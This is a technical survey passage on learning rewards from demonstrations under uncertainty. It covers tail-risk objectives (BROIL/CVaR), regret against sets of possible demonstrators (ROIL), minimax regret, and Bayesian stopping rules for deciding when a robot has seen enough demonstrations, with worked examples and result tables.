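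### One ambiguous demonstration on a grid

Brown and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid of white and red cells whose costs the learner doesn't know. The episode ends when the agent reaches the bottom right corner. A single demonstration reaches that corner through white cells only. It suggests that white is preferable to red and that leaving is good, but it doesn't show how bad red is or what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red.

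They drew 2,000 reward functions from this demonstration and set α to 0.95. At λ = 0, the margin version avoids all red cells, while the absolute version takes a shortcut through a red cell on the far right. At λ = 1, both versions give the same policy, which also takes a shortcut through red.

The version that optimizes only the worst returns walks over the suspicious cell because white cells might also carry a high penalty. Take two equally likely rewards, with penalties chosen for illustration. Under the first, the penalty is 1 for a white cell and 1.2 for a red one. Under the second, it is 0.1 for a white cell and 1.5 for a red one. The demonstrator crosses six white cells, and we ignore discounting.

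| | First reward | Second reward | Average return | Lowest return | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour over six white cells | −6 | −0.6 | −3.3 | −6 | 0 |
| Shortcut over three white cells and one red | −4.2 | −1.8 | −3.0 | −4.2 | −1.2 |

The shortcut has the better average and the better lowest return, because a long walk accumulates a large penalty if every cell has a high one. But the demonstrator would have incurred that penalty too, so a high penalty for white doesn't reduce the detour's margin. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, and only the shortcut exposes the learner to it.

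### Comparing methods without a true reward

To compare BROIL with other methods on the grid, Brown and colleagues computed each policy's return and its margin over the demonstrator under all 2,000 sampled rewards, then sorted the returns and the margins separately from lowest to highest. This let them compare the methods without choosing one reward as the true one.

One competitor was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals while behaving as randomly as possible. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells or moved away from the exit. The other competitor, a linear-programming version of worst-case apprenticeship learning, avoided red cells but also acted very randomly and didn't always leave quickly. Both BROIL versions did clearly better across the posterior, and the margin version beat both competitors on average return and tail risk.

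This comparison favors BROIL. Brown and colleagues didn't tell the worst-case learner which features are good and which are bad, because their own method infers the signs from the demonstration. Without that information, the worst-case learner had no means of outperforming the demonstrator.

BROIL also maximizes its score over the same list of rewards used to evaluate it, so for a given λ and performance measure, no other policy can have a higher weighted sum on that list. The comparison measures how much the other methods lose by ignoring the posterior, but it can't show that the posterior is right, because a learner that has misunderstood the demonstrator could also score highest.

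### Tasks too large for a linear program

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts the objective to continuous tasks such as controlling a robot arm. The learner repeatedly acts for a while, computes the return of the recorded behavior under every sampled reward, finds which rewards are in the tail, and adjusts the policy slightly to improve the weighted sum. Each reward's weight is its probability multiplied by λ if it is outside the tail, or by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if it is in the tail. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, these factors are 0.5 and 10.5.

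Javed and colleagues also derive this update for the margin. The demonstrator's return doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so it drops out of the gradient under each individual reward. Its only effect is to help determine which rewards are in the tail and receive the larger factor.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each feature contributes to the margin its weight times the difference between the learner's total for that feature and the demonstrator's. If the totals are equal, the contribution is zero whatever the weight, so uncertainty about the weight adds no risk. A cautious learner therefore has a reason to copy the demonstrator on features of uncertain value. Where the posterior strongly favors a positive or negative weight, the learner can still outperform the demonstrator by seeking or avoiding the feature more.

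Their experiments use absolute return, so they don't test whether the margin changes behavior in continuous tasks. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to collect trash and stay out of a gray border region. It learned a posterior from three pairs of demonstrations and a human's judgment of which was better in each pair. The robot collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the gray region. None of the five other methods collected more than 3.4 pieces or spent fewer than 1.2 steps there.

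One of those methods maximized the average reward of a posterior learned in the same way, and it collected only 1.6 pieces of trash. That average gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to picking up trash, so the robot gained little by collecting trash instead of staying there. Many individual rewards in the posterior gave the white area a negative weight, so a learner that accounts for these rewards can't rely on just staying there.

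Javed and colleagues report the result for λ = 0.8, the best value they tried. Choosing λ this way requires knowing what counts as success. They also found that training can become unstable when λ is close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail, so the learner had failed to optimize its own objective.

### When the best policy looks reckless

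Some later work uses CVaR for other kinds of uncertainty, which doesn't protect against inferring the wrong reward. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) includes a learner that mimics how often an expert visits each state, but its CVaR covers possible environment dynamics. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes language-model training in which CVaR covers the worst responses under one learned reward.

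In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use absolute return under the worst 10 percent of rewards in a posterior. In 100 random grids of 64 cells, the learner saw five short demonstrations that covered at most 25 cells. Unlike Brown and colleagues in the grid experiment, they also scored each policy under the true reward, which they had generated. The first two rows below show policies computed from samples of the exact posterior. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the random policy's return under the true reward and 100 is the optimal policy's, so a return under another reward can exceed 100.

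| | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10 percent of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reward policy | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Policy that maximizes CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Optimal policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random policy | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

Maximizing CVaR improved the tail by 2.2 points, which is less than the standard error of either figure, and made almost no difference under the true reward. The optimal policy for the true reward did far worse in the tail than both learned policies. Bajgar and colleagues explain that it doesn't avoid cells the demonstrations never covered, where the posterior still allows for negative rewards. A low score in the tail can therefore mean that a policy is bad, or that it is good for reasons the demonstrations didn't reveal.

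## Every policy the demonstrator might have: regret against a set

Comparing a learner with the demonstrator requires the demonstrator's return, which is usually estimated by counting how often each state and action appears in the recordings. These counts can mislead even if every recorded action is right. A driving instructor might spend a whole lesson on difficult junctions and never record an ordinary straight road. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the recordings may start from situations other than those the learner will face, or may consist of separate state-action pairs that don't form an episode. Such recordings show what the demonstrator does in a state but not how often the demonstrator would be in that state.

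Robust Offline Imitation Learning (ROIL) therefore compares the learner with every policy that takes the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states, whatever that policy does in other states. This set of policies replaces the estimated demonstrator as the reference.

### Every state demonstrated, and still the wrong policy

Doko and colleagues use a two-state environment to show how wrong counts can mislead a learner. In the first state, the agent can stay or leave. Staying carries a small risk of slipping into the second state, which has only one action and no way back. The demonstrator always stays. The dataset contains one demonstration for each state, so it covers everything the learner needs to know.

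Suppose the agent starts in the first state, the risk of slipping is 1 percent per step, and γ = 0.9. The occupancies of any policy then add up to 10:

| | Stay in state 1 | Leave state 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 9.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Estimate from the recordings | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Policy closest to the estimate | 5 | 0.45 | 4.55 |

A method that matches occupancies looks for the policy whose largest deviation from the estimate is smallest. The demonstrator's own policy deviates by 4.17. A policy that leaves the first state with a probability of about 8 percent per step deviates by only 0.45, so the method prefers it. If the true reward is 1 for each decision to stay, this policy earns 5 where the demonstrator earns 9.17. Generative adversarial imitation learning makes the same kind of mistake, and a second demonstration of each state wouldn't help, because the proportions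 would stay equal. (With a 1 percent risk, the occupancy formula in the paper gives a negative number, but recalculating from the transitions leads to the same conclusion.)

Behavioral cloning would work well here, since it only has to copy one action per state. ROIL also recovers the demonstrator's policy, because only one policy is consistent with the data.

### From the set to a linear program

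ROIL chooses the learner's policy from the set of possible demonstrators. It minimizes

the maximum, over demonstrators in the set and permitted rewards, of (demonstrator's return − learner's return)

For a given reward, the hardest demonstrator to match is one who takes the demonstrated actions and behaves optimally for that reward in every state without a demonstration. The standard therefore depends on the data, ranging from the optimal policy for each reward when there are no demonstrations to the demonstrator's own policy when every state has one.

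This looks hard to compute, because the demonstrator and the reward both vary and the regret multiplies one by the other. Doko and colleagues turn it into a linear program in four steps:

1. They replace policies with occupancies. A policy agrees with the data if, in every demonstrated state, all other actions have an occupancy of zero. This is a linear condition.
2. They assume, like Abbeel and Ng, that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, with the same bound on the weights. For a fixed learner, the largest regret over all possible demonstrators is a convex function of the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region. Each corner puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature, which leaves only 2k rewards to check.
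3. For each of these rewards, they compute the highest return of any possible demonstrator. This is an ordinary planning problem in which some actions are fixed.
4. They look for the learner's occupancies and the smallest number t such that, for each of the 2k rewards, t is at least the highest return from step 3 minus the learner's return.

Suppose there are two features, and the possible demonstrators have totals between 2 and 6 on feature 1 and between 3 and 4 on feature 2. If the learner's totals are x₁ and x₂, the conditions are t ≥ 6 − x₁, t ≥ x₁ − 2, t ≥ 4 − x₂ and t ≥ x₂ − 3. The first two together require t ≥ 2, and t = 2 requires x₁ = 4. Any x₂ between 3 and 4 then satisfies the other two. The learner therefore aims for the middle of the range on the feature the data leave most uncertain.

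Geometrically, the learner is at the Chebyshev center of the set, the point whose distance to the farthest member of the set is smallest. Distance here means the largest difference on any single feature, a measure determined by the bound on the weights. In two dimensions, finding the center therefore amounts to enclosing the set in the smallest possible square. For other popular distance measures, finding the center is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known.

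### Minimax regret when nothing has been demonstrated

If there are no demonstrations, every policy is a possible demonstrator, and ROIL becomes a case of minimax regret. Leonard Savage suggested this criterion without endorsing it, and Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to sequential problems with uncertain rewards. They look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the possible rewards, measuring regret against the optimal policy for each reward.

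In the left/right/safe problem, with A and B as the possible rewards, the regrets are:

| | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left or right by coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Always playing safe gives the smallest largest regret of any policy, including mixtures. A policy's returns under A and B add up to between 1, if it never plays safe, and 1.2, if it always does. The lower return is therefore at most 0.6, so the largest regret is at least 0.4.

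The answer changes if the signs of the weights are unknown. ROIL's bound on the weights also permits the reward −A, under which left earns −1, right 0 and safe −0.6. Safe then has a regret of 0.6, while the coin flip's regret never exceeds 0.5. With A and B as its two features and no data, ROIL would choose the coin flip.

Regan and Boutilier argue that minimax regret is less conservative than maximizing the lowest return, because it penalizes a policy only where some other policy would have done better. Suppose a third possible reward pays 0 for every action. Every policy now has a lowest return of 0, so they all tie on that criterion. But every policy has zero regret under the new reward, so safe still has the smallest maximum regret, 0.4.

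This comparison takes more computation. Regan and Boutilier allow any bounded region of rewards described by linear inequalities, and such a region can have far too many corners to list. For example, 50 rewards with separate upper and lower bounds produce 2⁵⁰ corners. Their algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, searches for the permitted reward under which that policy has the largest regret, adds that reward to the list, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search is so slow that exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10 percent.

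They used the result to decide which questions to ask a user about the reward. Each question is whether the reward for one state-action pair is above the middle of its current range, and the algorithm gives priority to pairs with wide ranges that matter to the current policy or its strongest competitor. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the largest possible regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, so the policy was known to be optimal even though the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. In a simulated computing center with 900 state-action pairs, the regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12 percent of the pairs.

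### A coin flip at the fork

ROIL can be too cautious in just one uncovered state. In another example by Doko and colleagues, the agent starts at a fork. Going left leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step, and going right leads to one with a reward of −1. The demonstrator goes left, but the dataset covers only the left state. With γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's discounted return is 9.

The recorded actions alone don't show which way the demonstrator went, and the sign of the reward is also unknown. ROIL goes left or right with equal probability and earns 0 on average. This is the correct choice by its own criterion, because its largest possible regret is 9, compared with 18 for always going left. Always going left could have a regret of 18 because the demonstrator might have gone right and the right state might be the good one. More recordings of the left state don't change this.

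A method that matches occupancies would go to the left state because that state appears all the time. Doko and colleagues offer two ways for ROIL to use this evidence, and both reintroduce the estimated demonstrator.

One remedy is to consider only rewards under which the estimated demonstrator is close to optimal. At the fork, this removes the rewards that favor the right state, so the learner goes left. The other is to consider only demonstrator policies whose feature totals lie within ε of the estimate. If ε is small, this also leaves only policies that go left. Doko and colleagues prove that the learner then falls short of the true demonstrator by at most ε plus the largest error in the estimated totals. This guarantee is essentially the same as the one for occupancy matching, so it is useful only when the estimate is good.

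The two-state example shows how a bad estimate can lead to keeping the wrong reward. Under a reward of 1 for staying, the demonstrator's return estimated from the recordings is 5, which is 4.17 below the optimum. Under a reward of 1 for being in the second state, the estimate is also 5, but this is 4 below the optimum. A cutoff between 4 and 4.17 would therefore discard the reward under which the demonstrator is optimal and keep one under which it performs very badly. The policy restriction also fails, because the demonstrator's true occupancies are 4.17 from the estimate and any smaller ε leaves the set empty.

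Rajaraman and colleagues' 2020 algorithm for known transition probabilities restricts the policies differently. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies every action in the first half. From the second half, it estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action after entering a state that doesn't appear in the first half. It then chooses the policy that comes closest to these frequencies among those that agree with the first half. Unlike ordinary matching, it can't override the actions in that half. However, it needs complete recordings of the demonstrator's own episodes, which ROIL was designed to do without.

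### Restricting the rewards without copying the actions

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider only rewards under which the demonstrator does well. The designer sets how far below optimal the demonstrator may be. But they let the learner depart from the demonstrated actions. Like Regan and Boutilier, they measure regret against the optimal policy for each reward.

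Suppose the demonstrator goes left, and the true reward may be A, B or any weighted average of them. If the demonstrator must be optimal, the learner goes left too. If the demonstrator may fall short of optimal by any amount, the learner takes the safe action. If the shortfall can be at most 0.1, A must have a weight of at least one half, so going left earns between 0.5 and 1, while the safe action earns 0.6. The learner then minimizes its largest regret by going left with probability 0.8 and taking the safe action otherwise. Its regret is 0.08 whether A's weight is one half or one. ROIL would always go left, because it copies demonstrated actions.

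Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict limit and adjusting it according to how well the learner performs, which requires a way to judge performance without the reward. In their tests, they scored policies with the simulator's hidden reward. Adding their method to an existing imitation learner improved its average score on three of four simulated robots and left the fourth unchanged. The largest gain was from 80.8 to 92.9, but the original method's score on that robot had a spread of ±17.6 over four runs.

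If the expert is exactly optimal, the center can also be a reward. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, study experts who minimize an unknown cost. The costs consistent with the expert's choices form a cone of directions. Treating the center of this cone as the true cost gives the best worst-case guarantee for an arbitrary new problem. If the narrowest round cone around these directions has 30 degrees between its axis and its side, the largest regret is sin 30° = 0.5, where 1 is the worst possible. Repeating this choice as new problems arrive can fail, because the learner may incur regret every time without learning anything useful about the cost.

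### Results on a grid

Doko and colleagues tested ROIL on a grid of 40 by 40 colored cells with a hidden reward for each color. They gave the learners up to 10,000 state-action pairs and averaged the results over ten runs. In one setting, the pairs came from the demonstrator's own episodes. In the other, the states came from an agent moving at random, and the demonstrator supplied the right action for each.

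A linear program that matches feature totals did very well on the demonstrator's own episodes. It did poorly with randomly chosen states, and more data didn't reliably help. ROIL worked well in both settings. Doko and colleagues also tested the restriction on rewards by sampling weights at random and keeping the 10 percent under which the estimated demonstrator came closest to optimal. They present these results as curves of return and worst-case regret.

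With 10,000 samples for 1,600 cells, each cell has about six samples on average, so a learner that copies recorded actions has little left to infer. The choice of reference matters more when data are scarce. In that setting, unrestricted ROIL could be quite conservative, and restricting the rewards improved it significantly, although the restriction again relies on the estimated demonstrator.

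## Random and optimal policies as the ends of a scale: a robot that decides when it has seen enough

Each new demonstration can narrow down what the reward might be, but it also takes up a person's time, so someone has to decide when the learner has enough. People find this hard to judge because they can't easily tell whether a robot's policy or learned reward matches what they want. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh and Brown (2022) let the robot decide by having it ask for demonstrations until it is confident that its policy is close enough to optimal under the demonstrator's reward, which it never observes. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) extended the tests to four simulated environments and to human demonstrators.

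"Close enough" is defined on a scale where the optimal policy scores 0 and the random policy scores 1. The robot can compute both ends for any candidate reward. It doesn't know which candidate is true, so it also needs the probability of each one.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat the demonstrator's actions as evidence about the reward. They start from a prior and multiply the prior probability of each reward by the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have acted as observed. For a single action a in state s, that probability is

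P(a in s, given R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions b. This formula, called a softmax, makes better actions more likely without ruling out mistakes. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches the optimal policy. Under this model, each choice depends only on the current state, so the probability of a set of demonstrations is the product of the action probabilities over its state-action pairs.

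Suppose rewards A and B from the left/right/safe problem are initially equally likely, β is 5, and the demonstrator goes left once. The probability of that choice is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰ + e³) = 0.876 under A and 0.006 under B, so A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993. If the demonstrator had chosen safe, the probability of that choice would have been 0.119 under both rewards, and the robot would have learned nothing about which one is true.

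Larger problems have too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through them. At each step, it proposes a neighboring reward and always moves there if that reward is more probable than the current one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed reward's probability divided by the current one's. After many steps, the rewards it has visited serve as samples from the posterior. Planning from scratch for each proposal would be slow, so the algorithm keeps the last optimal policy and revises it only if some other action has become better.

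The most probable reward alone can be misleading. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest. Trinh and Brown's robot chooses its policy by planning for the most probable reward, but then tests that policy against all the samples.

### Regret in units of the gap to random

For each sampled reward, the robot calculates the normalized regret of its policy:

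normalized regret = (optimal return − policy's return) / (optimal return − random policy's return)

This is a ratio of two differences in return, so it doesn't depend on the reward's units or zero point. In the left/right/safe problem, the denominator is 1 − 0.533 = 0.467 under both rewards.

| | Normalized regret under A | Normalized regret under B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2.143 |
| Safe | 0.857 | 0.857 |
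| Left or right by coin flip | 1.071 | 1.071 |
| Random policy | 1 | 1 |

A policy can score above 1 because the random policy is not the worst one. The coin flip does slightly worse than the random policy, which chooses safe a third of the time.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used the optimal policy as the reference. Because they did not divide by the gap, they had to fix the scale of the reward another way, by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1.

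### When the robot stops asking

The robot repeats these steps:

1. It asks for one demonstration, which consists of a state and the action the demonstrator takes there.
2. It updates the posterior, finds the most probable reward and plans an optimal policy for it.
3. It draws a few hundred rewards from the posterior and computes the normalized regret of its policy under each.
4. It sorts these values and reads off a high quantile, for instance the value that 95 percent of the samples do not exceed.
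5. If this bound is below a threshold chosen in advance, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

Because the list is finite, the quantile in step 4 is only an estimate. Brown and Niekum correct for this by taking a slightly higher entry. With N samples, a quantile level α and a confidence of 1 − δ, the position in the sorted list is

Nα + z × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For 500 samples, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, meaning a 95 percent quantile at 95 percent confidence, z is 1.645 and the robot uses the 483rd value instead of the 475th.

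The two percentages cover different risks. The quantile leaves out the 5 percent of the posterior where the policy does worst. The confidence level allows for error from drawing only 500 samples. Neither accounts for errors in the model of the demonstrator. The formula also treats the samples as independent, although successive steps of a random walk are correlated.

In the left/right/safe problem, suppose β is 1 and the demonstrator keeps going left. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of A by e, or about 2.7. The robot's policy is to go left, so its normalized regret is 0 under A and 2.143 under B. After three demonstrations, the probability of A is 0.953, just enough for the uncorrected rule. The corrected rule requires at least 483 of the 500 samples to be A, so the robot usually needs a fourth demonstration, which raises the probability to 0.982.

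At that point the bound drops from 2.143 to 0, even though B remains possible. CVaR, the measure of tail risk in BROIL, would still be about 0.77. With that measure and a threshold of 0.5, the robot would ask for a fifth demonstration. Brown and Niekum say that other risk measures can replace the quantile in their method.

The robot could not stop before it had evidence, however cautious it was about the reward. With no demonstrations, the safe policy has the smallest maximum regret of any policy, but its score of 0.857 is far above the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 that Trinh and Brown use. They don't go above 0.5 because they consider a policy unreasonable if it loses more than half as much as random behavior.

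### Trusting the demonstrator too much

The stopping time depends heavily on β, which the designer must set. With β = 5, the robot would have stopped after a single step to the left. If the demonstrator went left from habit and B is the true reward, the robot stops with a bound of 0 and an actual normalized regret of 2.143.

Brown and Niekum tested this kind of error with a demonstrator who took a random action 20 percent of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly reliable and tighter than a worst-case bound. With β at 50, the learner treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, and its bounds often fell below the true regret. Bajgar and colleagues varied both the assumed and actual skill of demonstrators, from random to optimal, and found it better to underestimate the skill slightly than to overestimate it. An underestimate makes the robot ask for demonstrations it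 doesn't need, while an overestimate can make it stop too early.

### What the older guarantees would require

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee can also be used to calculate how many demonstrations are enough, but the number is impractical for a robot that has to learn from a person. Trinh and Brown report that older bounds would require between 64,963 and 3,654,126 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives the lower number for four features, γ = 0.95, a permitted error of 0.5 and 95 percent confidence. Reducing the permitted error to 1/15 multiplies the requirement by 7.5², or 56.25, and gives the higher number.

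Brown and Niekum made a similar comparison on 200 random grids of 81 cells. They calculated two upper bounds on the regret of the same policies, one from the 95 percent quantile and one from Syed and Schapire's analysis.

| Demonstrations | Quantile bound | Older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

In these grids, the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so no policy can have a regret above 10. The older bound is still above 10 after nine demonstrations, so it rules out nothing. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations and would reach 0.94 only after 23,146 of them.

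The quantile bound was at or above the true regret in 98 percent of the grids. It can be much tighter because it ignores rewards that fit the demonstrations badly, while the older bound has to hold for every reward. That advantage depends on a good posterior, which was easy to get in this test because the true rewards came from the same range of weights as the learner's prior and the demonstrations were optimal, as the learner assumed.

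The choice of reference also matters when the policies are very different. Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration of a car that avoided collisions, stayed on the road and changed lanes at random. They then computed two bounds on the loss of three other driving policies. The worst-case bound compares each policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's, and the quantile bound compares each policy's return with the optimal return under each sampled reward.

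| | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driver who prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Driver who stays on the road and ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Driver who tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because staying in the right lane differs most from the demonstrator's totals. Collisions take up less time than driving in a lane, so they change the totals less. The quantile bound ranks the drivers correctly. The demonstrator steered around cars but showed no preference between lanes, so rewards that penalize collisions are more likely than rewards that penalize the right lane.

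### Tests in simulation

Trinh and Brown first tested their stopping rule in a grid of 25 cells with four kinds of terrain and in a driving simulator with three lanes, two off-road strips and other cars. The 2024 version has four environments, including one with continuous states. In the discrete environments, every demonstration covers a new state, so the share of states demonstrated measures how much work the demonstrator has to do. The simulator has a true reward, so the researchers can check whether the robot was right to stop.

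In the two original environments, the robot's bound was at or above its true normalized regret at least 95 percent of the time, at every threshold. The policies also chose an optimal action in at least 95 percent of states. Raising the threshold reduced the number of demonstrations and made the bound less accurate. The robot was usually right when it declared its policy good enough. Its typical mistake was to keep asking for demonstrations when its policy was already good enough, which happened at strict thresholds in the more complex environment.

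The upper bounds on regret were useful because they were reliable and fell quickly. In the small grid, both the bound and the true regret were close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Reliability alone would not make a bound useful, since a robot that always reported a huge number would also be reliable.

Trinh and Brown compared this rule with two simpler ones, neither of which estimates regret:

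- The robot stops when its policy hasn't changed over a fixed number of new demonstrations.
- The robot sets aside some demonstrations, learns from the others, and stops when its policy does well enough on the ones it set aside.

An unchanged policy can mean that the last few demonstrations were uninformative. This rule often stopped early, but the share of environments where it had found a fully optimal policy was low and varied a lot. The rule with held-out demonstrations needed many more demonstrations, especially with continuous states, and its accuracy was also low. These accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with the 95 percent above, because accuracy for the first simple rule means that every action is optimal, while for the quantile rule it only means that the bound covers the true regret.

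### Choosing where to ask

So far the demonstrator has picked the states for demonstrations. The robot can also choose, by asking for a demonstration in the state from which the quantile of its regret is highest. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed this rule. In Trinh and Brown's tests, it reduced the share of states in which the robot needed demonstrations by about 13 percent.

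The state with the highest regret isn't always the most useful one to ask about. A robot may face a large loss from its starting position because of a wrong turn much later. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it would learn more by asking at the turn. Under their method, the robot asks where it expects to gain the most information about whether its actions are good enough. It stops when the regret, which isn't divided by the gap between the optimal and random policies, is below ε with probability 1 − δ under the posterior.

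They also prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions, the first such result for active learning from demonstrators who make mistakes. The limit is very loose, and the robot can recognize success from its own posterior long before reaching it. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion questions. In a grid of 100 cells, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached that standard within 50.

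### Eleven people as demonstrators

For the 2024 study, the researchers recruited 11 people on a university campus. Each person taught the robot six times, once for every combination of two environments and three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. In the grid they received a reward to teach, and in the driving task they made up their own. After each round they saw the robot's policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they intended. The quantile rule used a threshold of 0.3.

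| | Share of states, grid | Rating, grid | Share of states, driving | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of normalized regret | 0.22 | 4.31 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 0.45 | 3.47 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.64 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

The differences in ratings were not statistically significant in either environment, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the policies learned with the quantile rule. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a real difference in preference. The differences in the share of states were significant, which shows that the rule saved participants work.

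At the same threshold, the robot needed over 60 percent fewer demonstrations from people than it had in simulation. Trinh and Brown suspect this is because people pick informative examples, whereas the simulation picked states at random. About 14 percent of people's demonstrations in the grid and 8 percent in the driving task were suboptimal, even though the drivers had written the reward themselves.

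### Percent improvement over an existing policy

Often the practical question is whether a new policy is better than one already in use, such as a robot's current controller. For this case, Trinh and Brown replace normalized regret with percent improvement:

percent improvement = (policy's return − baseline's return) / baseline's return × 100

The robot again computes the improvement under every sampled reward, but now takes a low quantile, so the true improvement is likely to be at least that large. In the 2022 tests, this rule led to better policies than the rule based on normalized regret but needed more demonstrations. It also often underestimated how good the policy was, and many policies that met the target failed the robot's test. Trinh and Brown recommend it when demonstrations are easy to collect and near-perfect performance matters.

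A more basic problem is that adding a constant to every return changes the percentage improvement, although it makes no difference to how anyone should act. If the new policy has a return of 12 and the baseline 10, the improvement is 20 percent. Adding 90 to both returns gives 102 and 100, and the improvement falls to 2 percent. Normalized regret stays the same: if the optimal return is 14 and the random policy's is 4, it is (14 − 12) / (14 − 4) = 0.2 before the change and (104 − 102) / (104 − 94) = 0.2 after it.

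When returns are negative, percent improvement can have the wrong sign. A policy that raises the return from −10 to −8 scores −20 percent. A fixed target may also be impossible to reach. In the left/right/safe problem, an optimal policy improves on the random one by only 87.5 percent, so a robot with a target of 100 percent would never see enough demonstrations to stop.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a benchmark built on video games, describes the same flaw in scores divided by a random player's score. In Freeway, a random player scores close to zero, so dividing by that score turns ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program scores above 1 on this scale. Later benchmarks for imitators avoid the problem by using a scale that runs from a random policy's score to an expert's.

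Trinh and Brown's general formula for improvement does not specify the divisor. Dividing by the gap between the optimal policy's return and the baseline's would give the share of the possible improvement that the new policy achieves, and any constant added to all returns would cancel. This measure would still be undefined under any reward for which the baseline is already optimal.

### Random behavior as the zero point

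Normalized regret has a weakness of its own when the robot combines several rewards. It divides the regret under each reward by a different gap, so rewards under which random behavior does well count for more. Take two equally likely rewards, C and D:

| | left | right | safe | Random policy | Gap to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Reward D | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

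Left has a regret of 0 under C and 0.3 under D, while right has a regret of 1 under C and 0 under D. Left is therefore better both on average and in the worst case. Dividing by the gaps multiplies regret by 1.5 under C and by 10 under D, so left scores 0 and 3, and right scores 1.5 and 0. Right is then better on both measures.

This reweighting would be reasonable if the scales of C and D were arbitrary, but in a softmax model with a known β, the size of a reward difference affects how often the demonstrator chooses each action. A demonstrator with reward D would choose left fairly often, because doing so lowers its reward by only 0.3. Normalizing discards the information that a mistake matters less under D than under C.

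The effect is just as large when the stakes are small. If left is worse than the other two actions by x, the random policy loses x/3 and always going left loses x, so always going left scores 3 even if x is a millionth. A few such rewards among the samples can keep the robot asking about a choice that hardly matters. When all actions are equally good, the gap between the optimal and random policies is zero and the measure is undefined. Near that point, small errors in estimated returns can produce very large scores or make the gap negative.

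This also affects the choice of which state to ask about. Trinh and Brown use plain regret for that choice and consider normalization unnecessary for comparing states. But the divisor differs between rewards, so normalizing could change which state has the highest quantile, just as it reverses the order of left and right under C and D.

The zero point also depends on which actions the designer lists. Suppose we add seven useless actions to the left/right/safe problem, each with a reward of 0 under both A and B. The random policy's return falls from 0.533 to 0.16, and the normalized regret of safe falls from 0.857 to 0.4 / 0.84 = 0.476. A robot with a threshold of 0.5 would now accept safe without any demonstrations, even though safe still earns 0.6 while the best action earns 1.

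## The best policy for the average reward

Usually no single policy is optimal under every candidate reward, but a learner can still look for the policy with the highest average return, weighting each candidate by its probability. This is the mean-reward policy, which BROIL returns when the designer ignores tail risk. The learner can find it by averaging the rewards first and then planning once.

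### Averaging first, then planning

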